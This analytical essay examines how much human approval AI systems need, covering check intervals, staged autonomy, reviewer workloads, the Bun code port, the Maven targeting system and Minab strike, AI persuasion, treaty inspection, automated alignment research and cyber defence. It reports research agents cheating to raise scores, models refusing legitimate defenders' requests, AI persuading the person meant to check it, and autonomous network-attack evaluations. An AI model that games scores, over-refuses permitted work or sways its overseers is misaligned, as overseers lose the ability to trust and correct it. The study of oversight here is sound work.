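| 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 10 | 111 | 11 |
| 25 | 129 | 5 |
| 50 | 165 | 3 |
| 100 | 273 | 3 |

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99, and the system redoes any stretch of work in which a check finds an error. Checking every ten steps instead of every step then removes about 90% of the checks and adds less than 10% to the system's work. If a check costs as much as r steps, the total cost of checking every k steps is proportional to (1 + r/k)/pᵏ. The cost is lowest with a check about every 10 steps if a check costs the same as one step, and about every 27 steps if it costs ten times as much. Expensive reviewers are therefore a reason to let a system work longer between checks, even when it is no more reliable.

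Real checkers miss things. Let d be the share of faulty blocks that the checker catches, and let q = pᵏ be the chance that a block is correct. A block passes if it is correct, or if it is faulty and the checker misses the fault. The chance that a passed block is really correct is

q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − d)]

and all ten blocks have to be correct for the job to succeed.

| Faulty blocks the checker catches | Chance that the 100-step job succeeds |
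|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 0% | 37% |

The columns match closely only because of the particular numbers chosen, and the match disappears in longer jobs. With a checker who catches 90% of faulty blocks, a 1,000-step job produces a correct result only about 35% of the time, slightly less often than a 100-step job with no checks. Imperfect checks slow the build-up of errors but don't stop it, so a task that runs for years needs either extremely good checkers or some way to repair mistakes that surface later.

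The assumption of independent errors is also too optimistic. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Where the agent always fails, sending the block back doesn't help, and a person has to do the work. Checkers also have blind spots. An inspector who doesn't know how companies disguise chip purchases will miss every disguised purchase, and errors that a system hid on purpose would be even harder to find.

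Finally, people must be able to undo a faulty block. ExxonMobil's drilling system roughly follows the pattern in the calculation. Its components reason in chains of three or four steps, because language models become less reliable over longer chains, and its repairs are reversible. If a step is irreversible, the check has to come before it, so the system must stop and wait.

### Permission that grows in stages

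Operators can begin with frequent checks and space them out as evidence accumulates. Under the framework from Zheng and colleagues, ExxonMobil could let the drilling system only recommend repairs at first, then permit it to carry them out once confidence had grown and mistakes were easier to undo. A system can also gain autonomy while its range of work stays narrow. For example, a regulator could let an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of creams and gels. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it went out, review decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then check only a weekly sample.

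Each stage of this imagined scheme lets the AI do more without a human decision, while the list of treatments stays the same. The short list makes the later stages tolerable, because a poor choice of acne cream does limited harm before somebody notices it. It also makes the cases in one stage good evidence about the next. If the AI could start prescribing heart drugs, its record with acne would be very weak evidence of how well it chose them.

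Neither stage can rule out rare errors. If the physician finds no errors in 100 independent cases, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 100 cases ((1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 cases without an error, the rate could still be about 0.6%. A harm that affects one patient in ten thousand would probably not appear in either stage, and a weekly sample would be slow to reveal it.

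Treaty inspectors could introduce their assistant in the same way. They might approve every lead at first, later review the assistant's choices after the fact, and eventually check only a sample, including some sites it rejected. They could learn from the result of each lead. The operators of a worldwide shutdown of AI projects would have no such series of small cases to learn from. They could rehearse parts of the shutdown, but they would have to decide how much to let the system do alone before seeing it do the whole job.

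## Speed: when human approval becomes the limit

Human checks take time as well as labour. The system has to wait while a person decides, and some tasks can't be delayed. Whether the delay matters depends on which kind of speed the task requires: the speed of one copy, the output of many copies, or a response before a deadline set by events or an opponent.

A thousand copies of the treaty inspectors' assistant could sort a thousand invoices in the time one copy takes to sort one, but they could not trace a hidden data centre through ten shell companies much faster than a single copy could. Each search reveals which company to look up next, so the speed of the trace depends on how fast one copy works. If a satellite image shows workers loading chips onto lorries, the inspectors have only until the lorries leave to act, however fast the assistant is.

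### Fast minds and fast progress

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a *speed superintelligence*, a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. One example is a human brain copied into a computer and run 10,000 times faster than the original. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. An official who took five minutes to approve a request would delay such a mind by the equivalent of five weeks. Bostrom treats many lesser minds working together as a separate form, *collective superintelligence*, which corresponds to the output of many copies.

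MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) compares hardware to argue that thinking could be much faster than human thought. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors can switch billions of times a second, a ratio of around ten million. An AI would not think ten million times faster than a person, because one step of thought may take many transistor operations. Today's systems fall far short of that ratio.

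The essay also claimed that AI is vastly better than every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. Critics replied that this was false of chess, essay writing and programming, where AI was useful for years before it beat the best people, if it has done so at all. One defender conceded that the claim was exaggerated and proposed a weaker one, that people usually can't keep up with AI a few years after it becomes competitive with professionals. The critics answered that those few years matter a great deal, because people would have roughly human-level AI to help with safety work before anything much stronger existed.

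The critics seem right that the hardware argument provides little evidence about the pace of AI development. It suggests how fast a system could eventually think, but not how many years people have left to arrange supervision before a system reaches that speed.

### How human work limits acceleration

Suppose people do a whole job in time T. An AI then takes over everything except a share h of the original work time, and does its part s times as fast as people did. The human part still takes hT. The AI's part used to take (1 − h)T and now takes (1 − h)T/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

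speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

Suppose people keep five hours of decisions in a 100-hour job (h = 0.05), and an AI does the rest 100 times as fast as they would. The AI finishes its 95 hours of work in 57 minutes. The job now takes just under six hours, about 17 times faster than before, and people account for 84% of that time.

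| Share of the work that stays human | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |

However fast the AI becomes, the speedup cannot exceed 1/h, where h is the share of the work that people keep. If people keep 5%, replacing an AI that is 100 times as fast as people with one that is 1,000 times as fast raises the speedup only from 17 to 20. Keeping the slower AI and cutting the human share to 1% raises it to 50. As AI gets faster, the easiest way to gain more speed is therefore to reduce the human share of the work.

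This creates pressure in a race. If a safety team leaves 5% of its work to people and a rival project leaves only 1%, the rival accelerates about three times as much with the same AI. The safety team could accept being slower or try to slow the rival down. This is one argument for an agreement that binds both.

The formula assumes that the human and AI parts happen one after the other. With h = 0.05 and s = 100, overlapping them completely raises the speedup only from 17 to 20, because the job still takes as long as its human part. Adding people helps if they can divide the decisions, but not when one minister must sign. The nights and weekends a request spends on the minister's desk also count towards h.

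### How many reviewers a thousand agents need

The formula treats the amount of human work as fixed, but approval work grows with the number of copies. Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 agents, each agent takes six consequential actions an hour, and a person needs five minutes to review each one. The agents produce 6,000 requests an hour. Reviewing them takes 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours of work for every hour that passes, so the organisation needs 500 reviewers at any moment. In general,

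reviewers needed = agents × actions per agent per hour × hours per review

If the agents run day and night, filling those 500 seats takes about 2,100 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sick leave. Even then the reviewers would have no spare capacity, so a queue would build up whenever several agents needed a decision at once.

An organisation with only 50 reviewers can either make the agents wait, which cuts their output by 90%, or keep them working at full speed and give each request 30 seconds of review. The second option makes each approval a much weaker check, although it looks better because the agents don't slow down and a person still approves every action.

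Making each copy faster has the same effect as adding copies. If the 1,000 agents worked ten times as fast and their actions were just as consequential, they would need 5,000 reviewers.

### Which decisions can wait

Choosing a data centre for a treaty inspection can usually wait a day, and a wrong choice could embarrass a government, so human approval is worth the delay. Other tasks lose all their value if they wait. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* relays an Air Force commander's account that AI cut the time threat intelligence takes to reach aircraft crews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Adding a five-minute review of each warning would still leave the process faster than the old one, but a missile might reach the aircraft before the crew was warned.

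Warnings are a fairly easy case, because the crew still decides what to do about them and a false alarm probably does little harm. The hardest tasks combine a short deadline with an action that nobody can undo. Some cyber defence may be like this, since cutting off a hospital's network to stop an attack could hurt patients. But even Eliezer Yudkowsky's deadline of three months to two years for a decisive act leaves time to approve a plan, though perhaps not every step in it.

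For work that can't wait, people can approve rules in advance, which is the highest level of permission on the scale from Zheng and colleagues. An inspectorate could let its assistant order a new satellite image whenever cooling equipment appears at an undeclared site, but forbid it to contact any government. In the example of 1,000 agents, rules that covered 95% of the actions would leave 300 requests an hour, which would need 25 reviewers instead of 500.

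A rule works well if the system can reliably recognise when it applies and if the permitted action does limited harm when the system is wrong. It works badly in situations that nobody foresaw when writing it. An opponent who learns the rule can also exploit it, for instance by installing cooling equipment at empty warehouses until the assistant has spent the inspectors' budget for satellite images.

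### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large project that ran mostly on rules set in advance. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the result.

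Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns in the code. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide, which Sumner read over, and tried the guide on three of the 1,448 files. In the full run, one copy of Claude translated each file, two other copies looked for mistakes, and another round of work fixed what they found. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

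At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once and produced around 1,300 lines a minute. No person could have approved that line by line. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, and a person would have had to read 64 lines a minute without sleep to get through them in 11 days. Sumner instead monitored the process and changed its rules when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, for example, the copies started disrupting one another's work with commands that shelved or discarded unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude add a rule against those commands, and the run resumed.

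People also made the final decision. Bun's existing test suite had more than a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Once every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand, then merged the new code. Releasing it was a separate, later decision.

Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. On that estimate, the port was about 33 times faster, so by the formula, the work people still did can't have made up more than about 3% of the original work time.

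Sumner counts 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before the port and broke after it, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary update was lost because it was inside a type of check that Rust leaves out of released programs. Willison (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on the new version since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed the change.

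The Bun port had three advantages that most strategic tasks lack. Tests could detect many mistakes without a person, the old version was still available if the new one failed, and no opponent was trying to sabotage the work. A treaty inspectorate, for example, has no test suite to check whether a list of suspicious sites is complete.

### A thousand targets in a day

Military targeting has none of these advantages. Maven Smart System is a Pentagon software platform built mainly by Palantir. It combines data from satellites, drones and many other sources, marks possible targets and ranks the weapons available to strike them. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, human analysts remain responsible for checking the AI's labels, and a user orders the strike.

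Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. It also cites an assessment of earlier exercises, in which a targeting team of roughly 20 people matched one of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the pace of strikes on Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

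Whether people could carefully review a thousand targets in 24 hours depended largely on how many reviewers there were and how early they started. That pace is one target every 86 seconds, but many reviewers can work at the same time. If each target needed an hour of review, 42 reviewers at any moment would be enough, and the US military could surely have supplied them. Much of the review could also have happened before the war, because buildings don't move.

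### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed a fence between the school and the base by 2016, and a separate entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The US military's target database still listed the site as part of the base.

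People disagree about how much AI contributed to the mistake. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human analysts. The base had probably been on a target list that the military compiled over decades. On this account, analysts missed changes in the images and public information about the school that an AI with access to both might have caught.

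In July, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* reported CNN's finding that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that information about possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the warnings were embedded in the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

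Bloomberg's September investigation, which relied on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, gave more weight to AI's role. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the failures those officials described: old intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' account of the investigation, Maven included the site among its recommended targets, and some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted those recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes.

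*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's retelling of the investigation, adds that some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but that it didn't. The newsletter also reports that the command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike. One person working without a break would have had 86 seconds for each of that day's targets, while ten people splitting the targets would have had about 14 minutes for each.

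Palantir rejected the blame. Erfan quotes the company telling Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and reports that it saw no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, however, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers missed. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, so all of these accounts rest largely on anonymous sources.

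These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. None disputes that the military's own records were wrong before Maven used them. That error survived for years when nobody was in a hurry, so haste can't explain it, but haste could explain why nobody caught it at the end, if commanders did skip the warnings to save time. The strike is therefore weak evidence that AI misidentifies targets, and better evidence that a fast system can let an old mistake lead to an irreversible act. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, similarly warns in O'Connor's article that AI which simply copies existing military tasks can speed up errors based on unchallenged assumptions.

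Human approval evidently didn't prevent the strike. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision process. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. More time would have done little to help an approver who saw only the outdated record.

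A stricter rule might have helped more than another human approval. Commanders could override the alerts about old intelligence just when they were busiest. The platform could instead have held back any target with outdated images until someone had looked at a new one. Before the war began, commanders would have had to accept that this would slow the first day of the campaign.

Treaty inspectors could make the same mistake at a much slower pace. Suppose their AI assistant clears a data centre because an old record lists it as a warehouse, and a supervisor approves the decision after reading the assistant's summary. The supervisor might miss the error even with all afternoon to review it, because catching it takes a new satellite image or a visit.

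## What tasks that buy time require

AI could help people delay uncontrollable AI by inspecting compliance with treaties, informing and persuading decision-makers, speeding up safety research or strengthening cyber defences. If the hypothesis is right, all four jobs mainly need broad knowledge and good judgement, with people making the decisions. This description fits inspection and advice well, research only in part, and cyber defence least.

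### Why people could keep the decisions

*AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI labour makes AI more capable, which speeds up the next round. In the safety loop, people use AI they can control to improve safety research, risk assessment and restraint, and those improvements let them safely use somewhat more capable AI. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

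The help can come from many modest contributions, which Carlsmith calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". An AI might forecast the effects of an export rule, draft a compromise between two governments, or look for errors in a company's safety tests. People can judge each contribution separately and discard the bad ones. No single contribution has to be decisive, so a weak AI could buy time even if some writers are right that no weak AI could end the risk.

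*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar case with more examples. Forethought wants developers to build tools that help people see problems coming, tools that help them reach agreements, and tools against particular dangers such as stolen AI models or engineered viruses. In most of the examples, a person receives the output, such as a forecast, a draft deal or a warning. Even a few months' head start could matter if a protective tool then arrives before the danger. Anyone can start building such a tool, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require wide agreement.

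Delay and AI assistance also make each other more valuable. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Pausing there would give people time to use very good AI help. Carlsmith is not sure that the sweet spot exists, or that it would last long enough to be useful. The essay treats capability as a single quantity, which one commenter called an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. The simplification matters here because a system might have the breadth to help long before it could act alone on a large scale.

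Weston and Foerster (2025), two Meta researchers, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that keeping people involved in AI research is faster as well as safer. They call this *co-improvement* and contrast it with self-improving AI, which is meant to remove people from the work as soon as possible. They reason that people and AI are currently good at different things and AI can't yet do all of AI research alone, so a mixed team should find the next major advance sooner. People who take part at every stage, from choosing problems to analysing errors, also have more chances to steer the work away from harm. AI tends to improve at whatever developers target, as it did at coding, so Weston and Foerster want tests and training data for research collaboration.

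The claim about speed holds only while people still contribute something that the AI can't. After that, waiting for them limits how much the work can accelerate. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, so the speed advantage is probably temporary. The safety argument could still hold, but keeping people involved would then mean slower progress. Co-improvement is also a plan for reaching superintelligence sooner, so it buys time only if it speeds up safety work more than the rest of AI research.

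### Informing and persuading decision-makers

A minister considering a chip treaty might ask an AI adviser in one afternoon how much computing a dangerous system needs, what a pause would cost, whether a rival would cheat and what the courts would allow. Nobody can list all the questions in advance, so the adviser needs high generality. It needs little autonomy, because the minister asks the questions, reads the answers and decides. It usually doesn't need to be fast either, because an answer the next day is soon enough.

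The adviser also needs reliable judgement, which current models often lack. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, although two of them lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. A minister's office could still use such a model for first drafts, but somebody would have to check them.

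Forecasts are easier to check than general advice, because people can compare them with what happened. Forethought suggests that an AI with a strong forecasting record could help rival parties agree on what to expect. But losing control of AI has no precedent. If a system had predicted chip sales well for five years, people would have some reason to trust its forecasts about chips, but much less reason to trust its forecasts about whether a particular model will resist correction.

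Persuading people is a separate skill, and AI already does it better than skilled people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how many points further the AI moved opinions than each group of people did.

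| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against an AI limited to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

The last row suggests that the AI's advantage came from its speed. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The limits cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

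Mass persuasion is an exception to the hypothesis. It requires a lot of speed and autonomy, even though each conversation is short. Nobody could approve a 294-word message in under a second, so an organisation that wanted the full advantage would have to write instructions once and let the AI conduct thousands of conversations.

Mass persuasion probably would not buy much time. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had given them false information. Opponents of a treaty could use the same models. A treaty also needs support that lasts for years, and the effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about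 21 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by about 7, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

The participants were also online volunteers talking to strangers, while a minister has advisers, party colleagues and opponents who will dispute each claim. The experiments are therefore better evidence about public campaigns than about private advice. But they suggest a weakness in human approval, because an AI that argues for its own recommendation may persuade the person meant to check it.

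### Verifying limits on chips and training

The inspectors' assistant has a more predictable job than the minister's adviser. It needs medium generality, since the job covers several fields but the inspectors know in advance which ones. It needs little autonomy, because people decide which visits to make and how to respond.

An AI system that screens sites for inspectors needs to be very reliable, partly because violations are rare. Suppose it screens 10,000 sites, of which five break the rules. If it flags 90% of the violators and 1% of the compliant sites, inspectors have about 105 sites to visit, of which four or five are real violations. If it flags 10% of the compliant sites instead, the list grows to about 1,000 without catching any more violators. A high rate of false alarms can therefore make it impractical for humans to make the decisions, even when the task isn't urgent.

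Missed sites are a harder problem. If the assistant's errors are independent, it has only a 59% chance of flagging all five violators (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). One hidden project could defeat the treaty, so inspectors would want other ways to find sites, such as tips from employees and random visits.

Speed is needed mostly to handle volume, since many copies of the AI may have to read many records. A large training run takes weeks or months, so the inspectors can usually take a day to approve a visit. If developers learned to train dangerous systems with far fewer chips, the inspectors would have more and smaller sites to check and perhaps less time to stop each run.

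Forethought suggests that governments might also trust AI inspectors not to leak sensitive information, which human inspectors can't easily guarantee. An AI could examine a rival's data centre and report only whether it complied. But people couldn't check the AI's conclusion if they weren't allowed to see the evidence. Governments would have to test the inspector thoroughly beforehand and then accept its verdict, which would give it more autonomy than an ordinary assistant has.

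Using AI to enforce a treaty would raise the requirements further. Forethought thinks that sufficiently robust AI could enforce some treaty provisions. Carlsmith lists military enforcement among the possible uses of AI for safety but calls it one of the scariest. A treaty that leaves enforcement to governments avoids this problem but depends on them to act.

### What no new AI capability can supply

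A chip treaty could fail even with a perfect assistant, because governments might not want the treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, helps separate the question of what governments want from the question of what the assistant can do. In its preferred plan, countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They later use it for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that lasts until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, which might take decades.

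Many of the steps need no AI. Governments can agree on what would trigger a halt, pass laws that require owners to register chips, hire inspectors and write emergency plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* pointed out that physical inspections could begin today. The agenda says that countries should be able to halt development "if and when there is sufficient political will", and it lists "Difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of its preferred plan.

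Other steps depend on technical work. The agenda's questions include which computers would need monitoring after a halt began, how inspectors could tell that known computers weren't being used to violate it, and how much computing future systems will require. AI could help answer all of these and make inspections cheaper. Cheaper inspections might make a treaty more attractive to a government that supports the idea but doubts that anyone could enforce it.

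AI could also help governments find a deal. Forethought notes that negotiations often miss agreements that would benefit everyone, especially when time is short, many parties are involved or the parties can't share information openly. An AI could search a large number of possible terms and show each side the ones it might accept. This would help most when governments want an agreement but can't work out the details. A better draft is unlikely to persuade a government that believes it will win the race.

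Political will is probably what the chip treaty lacks most, and giving an AI more autonomy wouldn't supply it. An AI that tried to create it through covert mass persuasion would be doing a very different job from advising a minister. Forethought itself warns that coordination tools could help small groups gain and keep power at everyone else's expense.

### Speeding up safety research

Safety research buys time less directly. Better methods might let people control systems that they can't control with today's, so progress postpones the point at which AI becomes uncontrollable. It also makes any pause more productive. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sets a target of an AI that does this research at least as well as the top human experts, because people could then get the same results much faster.

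AI may already be close to that target on problems with clear measurements. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and inventing facts, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing and trying training methods, and sharing the results. Each trial used about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

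The score for each benchmark b measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed(b) = (score after training − original score) / (1 − original score)

A value of 1 means perfect performance and 0 means no improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values over several benchmarks, so a method couldn't win by improving only one easy measure. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 0% on a third scores zero overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.

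The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven problems for which experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human ideas. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

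The comparison favoured the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each problem. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also tends to exaggerate the winner's quality. And the winning methods lowered scores for following instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The safeguard against lost capability didn't catch these drops because the test was too small to detect them reliably.

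Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well, so human guidance didn't speed up this part of the research. This weakens the case for co-improvement, but people had still chosen the problems, benchmarks and rules that determined what counted as success.

The experiment also shows that useful research agents need a fair amount of autonomy. A person could hardly have approved each of the 1,601 methods before it ran, so another AI checked the code against fixed rules. A later review found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%), mostly by agents that reran a model hoping for a luckier score. This freedom was tolerable because a bad method wasted only half an hour on one chip and people could discard it.

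#### Choosing what to research

Agents do much worse when there is no clear measure of success. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. They used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had confident preferences after discussing their disagreements. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

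Suppose a judge compares eight proposals in a three-round knockout contest. If the judge picks the better proposal in each pair 77% of the time, the best of the eight has a 46% chance of winning (0.77³). That chance falls to 22% if the judge is right 60% of the time, and to 12.5% if the judge picks at random. A lab that let the model choose would often spend months on a weaker proposal.

The test is small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The 60% result is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing, but it is clearly below the human estimate. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so strength at other work doesn't guarantee good judgement here.

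*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger study, supports the same conclusion. It gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at citing the same work and 18% at arriving at the same ideas. They picked up the communities' tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete plans. The test measures similarity to human choices better than it measures quality, because an original idea that nobody else had would also score badly.

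These mistakes matter most when researchers decide whether a new system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe even if no agent sabotages the work. Copies of one model share training data and blind spots, so they can all make the same mistake. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all the studies share a flawed method that hides the danger, the risk of missing it is at least 5%, however many studies the agents add.

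Human review helps less than it seems to. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research runs at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes. Researchers who looked through the logs often got a biased or wrong impression. The agents also sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score, and it was hard to predict when.

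Co-improvement is therefore most convincing for choosing problems, designing tests and judging safety. The agents already work well alone when searching through possible fixes within fixed rules. People can keep making the important decisions in safety research, but they need time to understand the results, and competition with capabilities research may not leave them enough.

### Cyber defence

Better cyber defences buy time partly by preventing the theft of leading AI models. Theft lets more groups use these models to develop advanced AI, which makes a coordinated pause harder. Better defences also make it harder for an AI system to copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control.

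Attackers' tools have improved rapidly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations, and in December its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest one, Zero Energy, without human help. Zero Energy had stronger security than the earlier network and, unlike it, no attack route planted by the designers.

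GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute put GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168 per run. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

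The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. But even that lower rate would help defenders little, because at $168 an attempt, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attempts.

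An earlier test is somewhat more encouraging for defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but didn't succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% on evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A security team that monitors its network might therefore stop attacks that succeed in an unmonitored simulation, although neither test measured this directly.

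#### Do defenders have to act without approval?

Much defensive work happens before an attack. An AI can search a company's software for flaws and write repairs, and an engineer can test each repair before installing it. This work needs high competence but little autonomy. It also needs speed, because attackers can search for the same flaws. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in August 2026, after many of them found that leading models refused their requests.

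Finding a flaw is often quicker than getting every affected organisation to fix it. Axios reports that Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, told a panel there would be "a near-term window where offense is uniquely advantaged". Military and private-sector officials at the same event said companies needed to invest in autonomous defences.

An attack in progress leaves less time for approval, but an engineer who takes 20 minutes to approve a response can still interrupt a five-hour attack if an alarm goes off early enough. The engineer can't do this while asleep or handling hundreds of other alarms. Future attacks may also be much faster.

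Whether the defender should wait depends on what it wants to do. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the extra damage an attack would do while the defender waits for approval, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better on average if pL > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that disconnecting one laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work, and waiting during a real attack costs $10,000. The defender should then disconnect the laptop if the alarm has more than about a 2% chance of being real. If disconnecting a whole hospital by mistake does $5 million of harm and waiting costs $1 million, the threshold rises to 83%. A person should probably make that decision anyway, because nobody can estimate such figures precisely in the middle of an attack.

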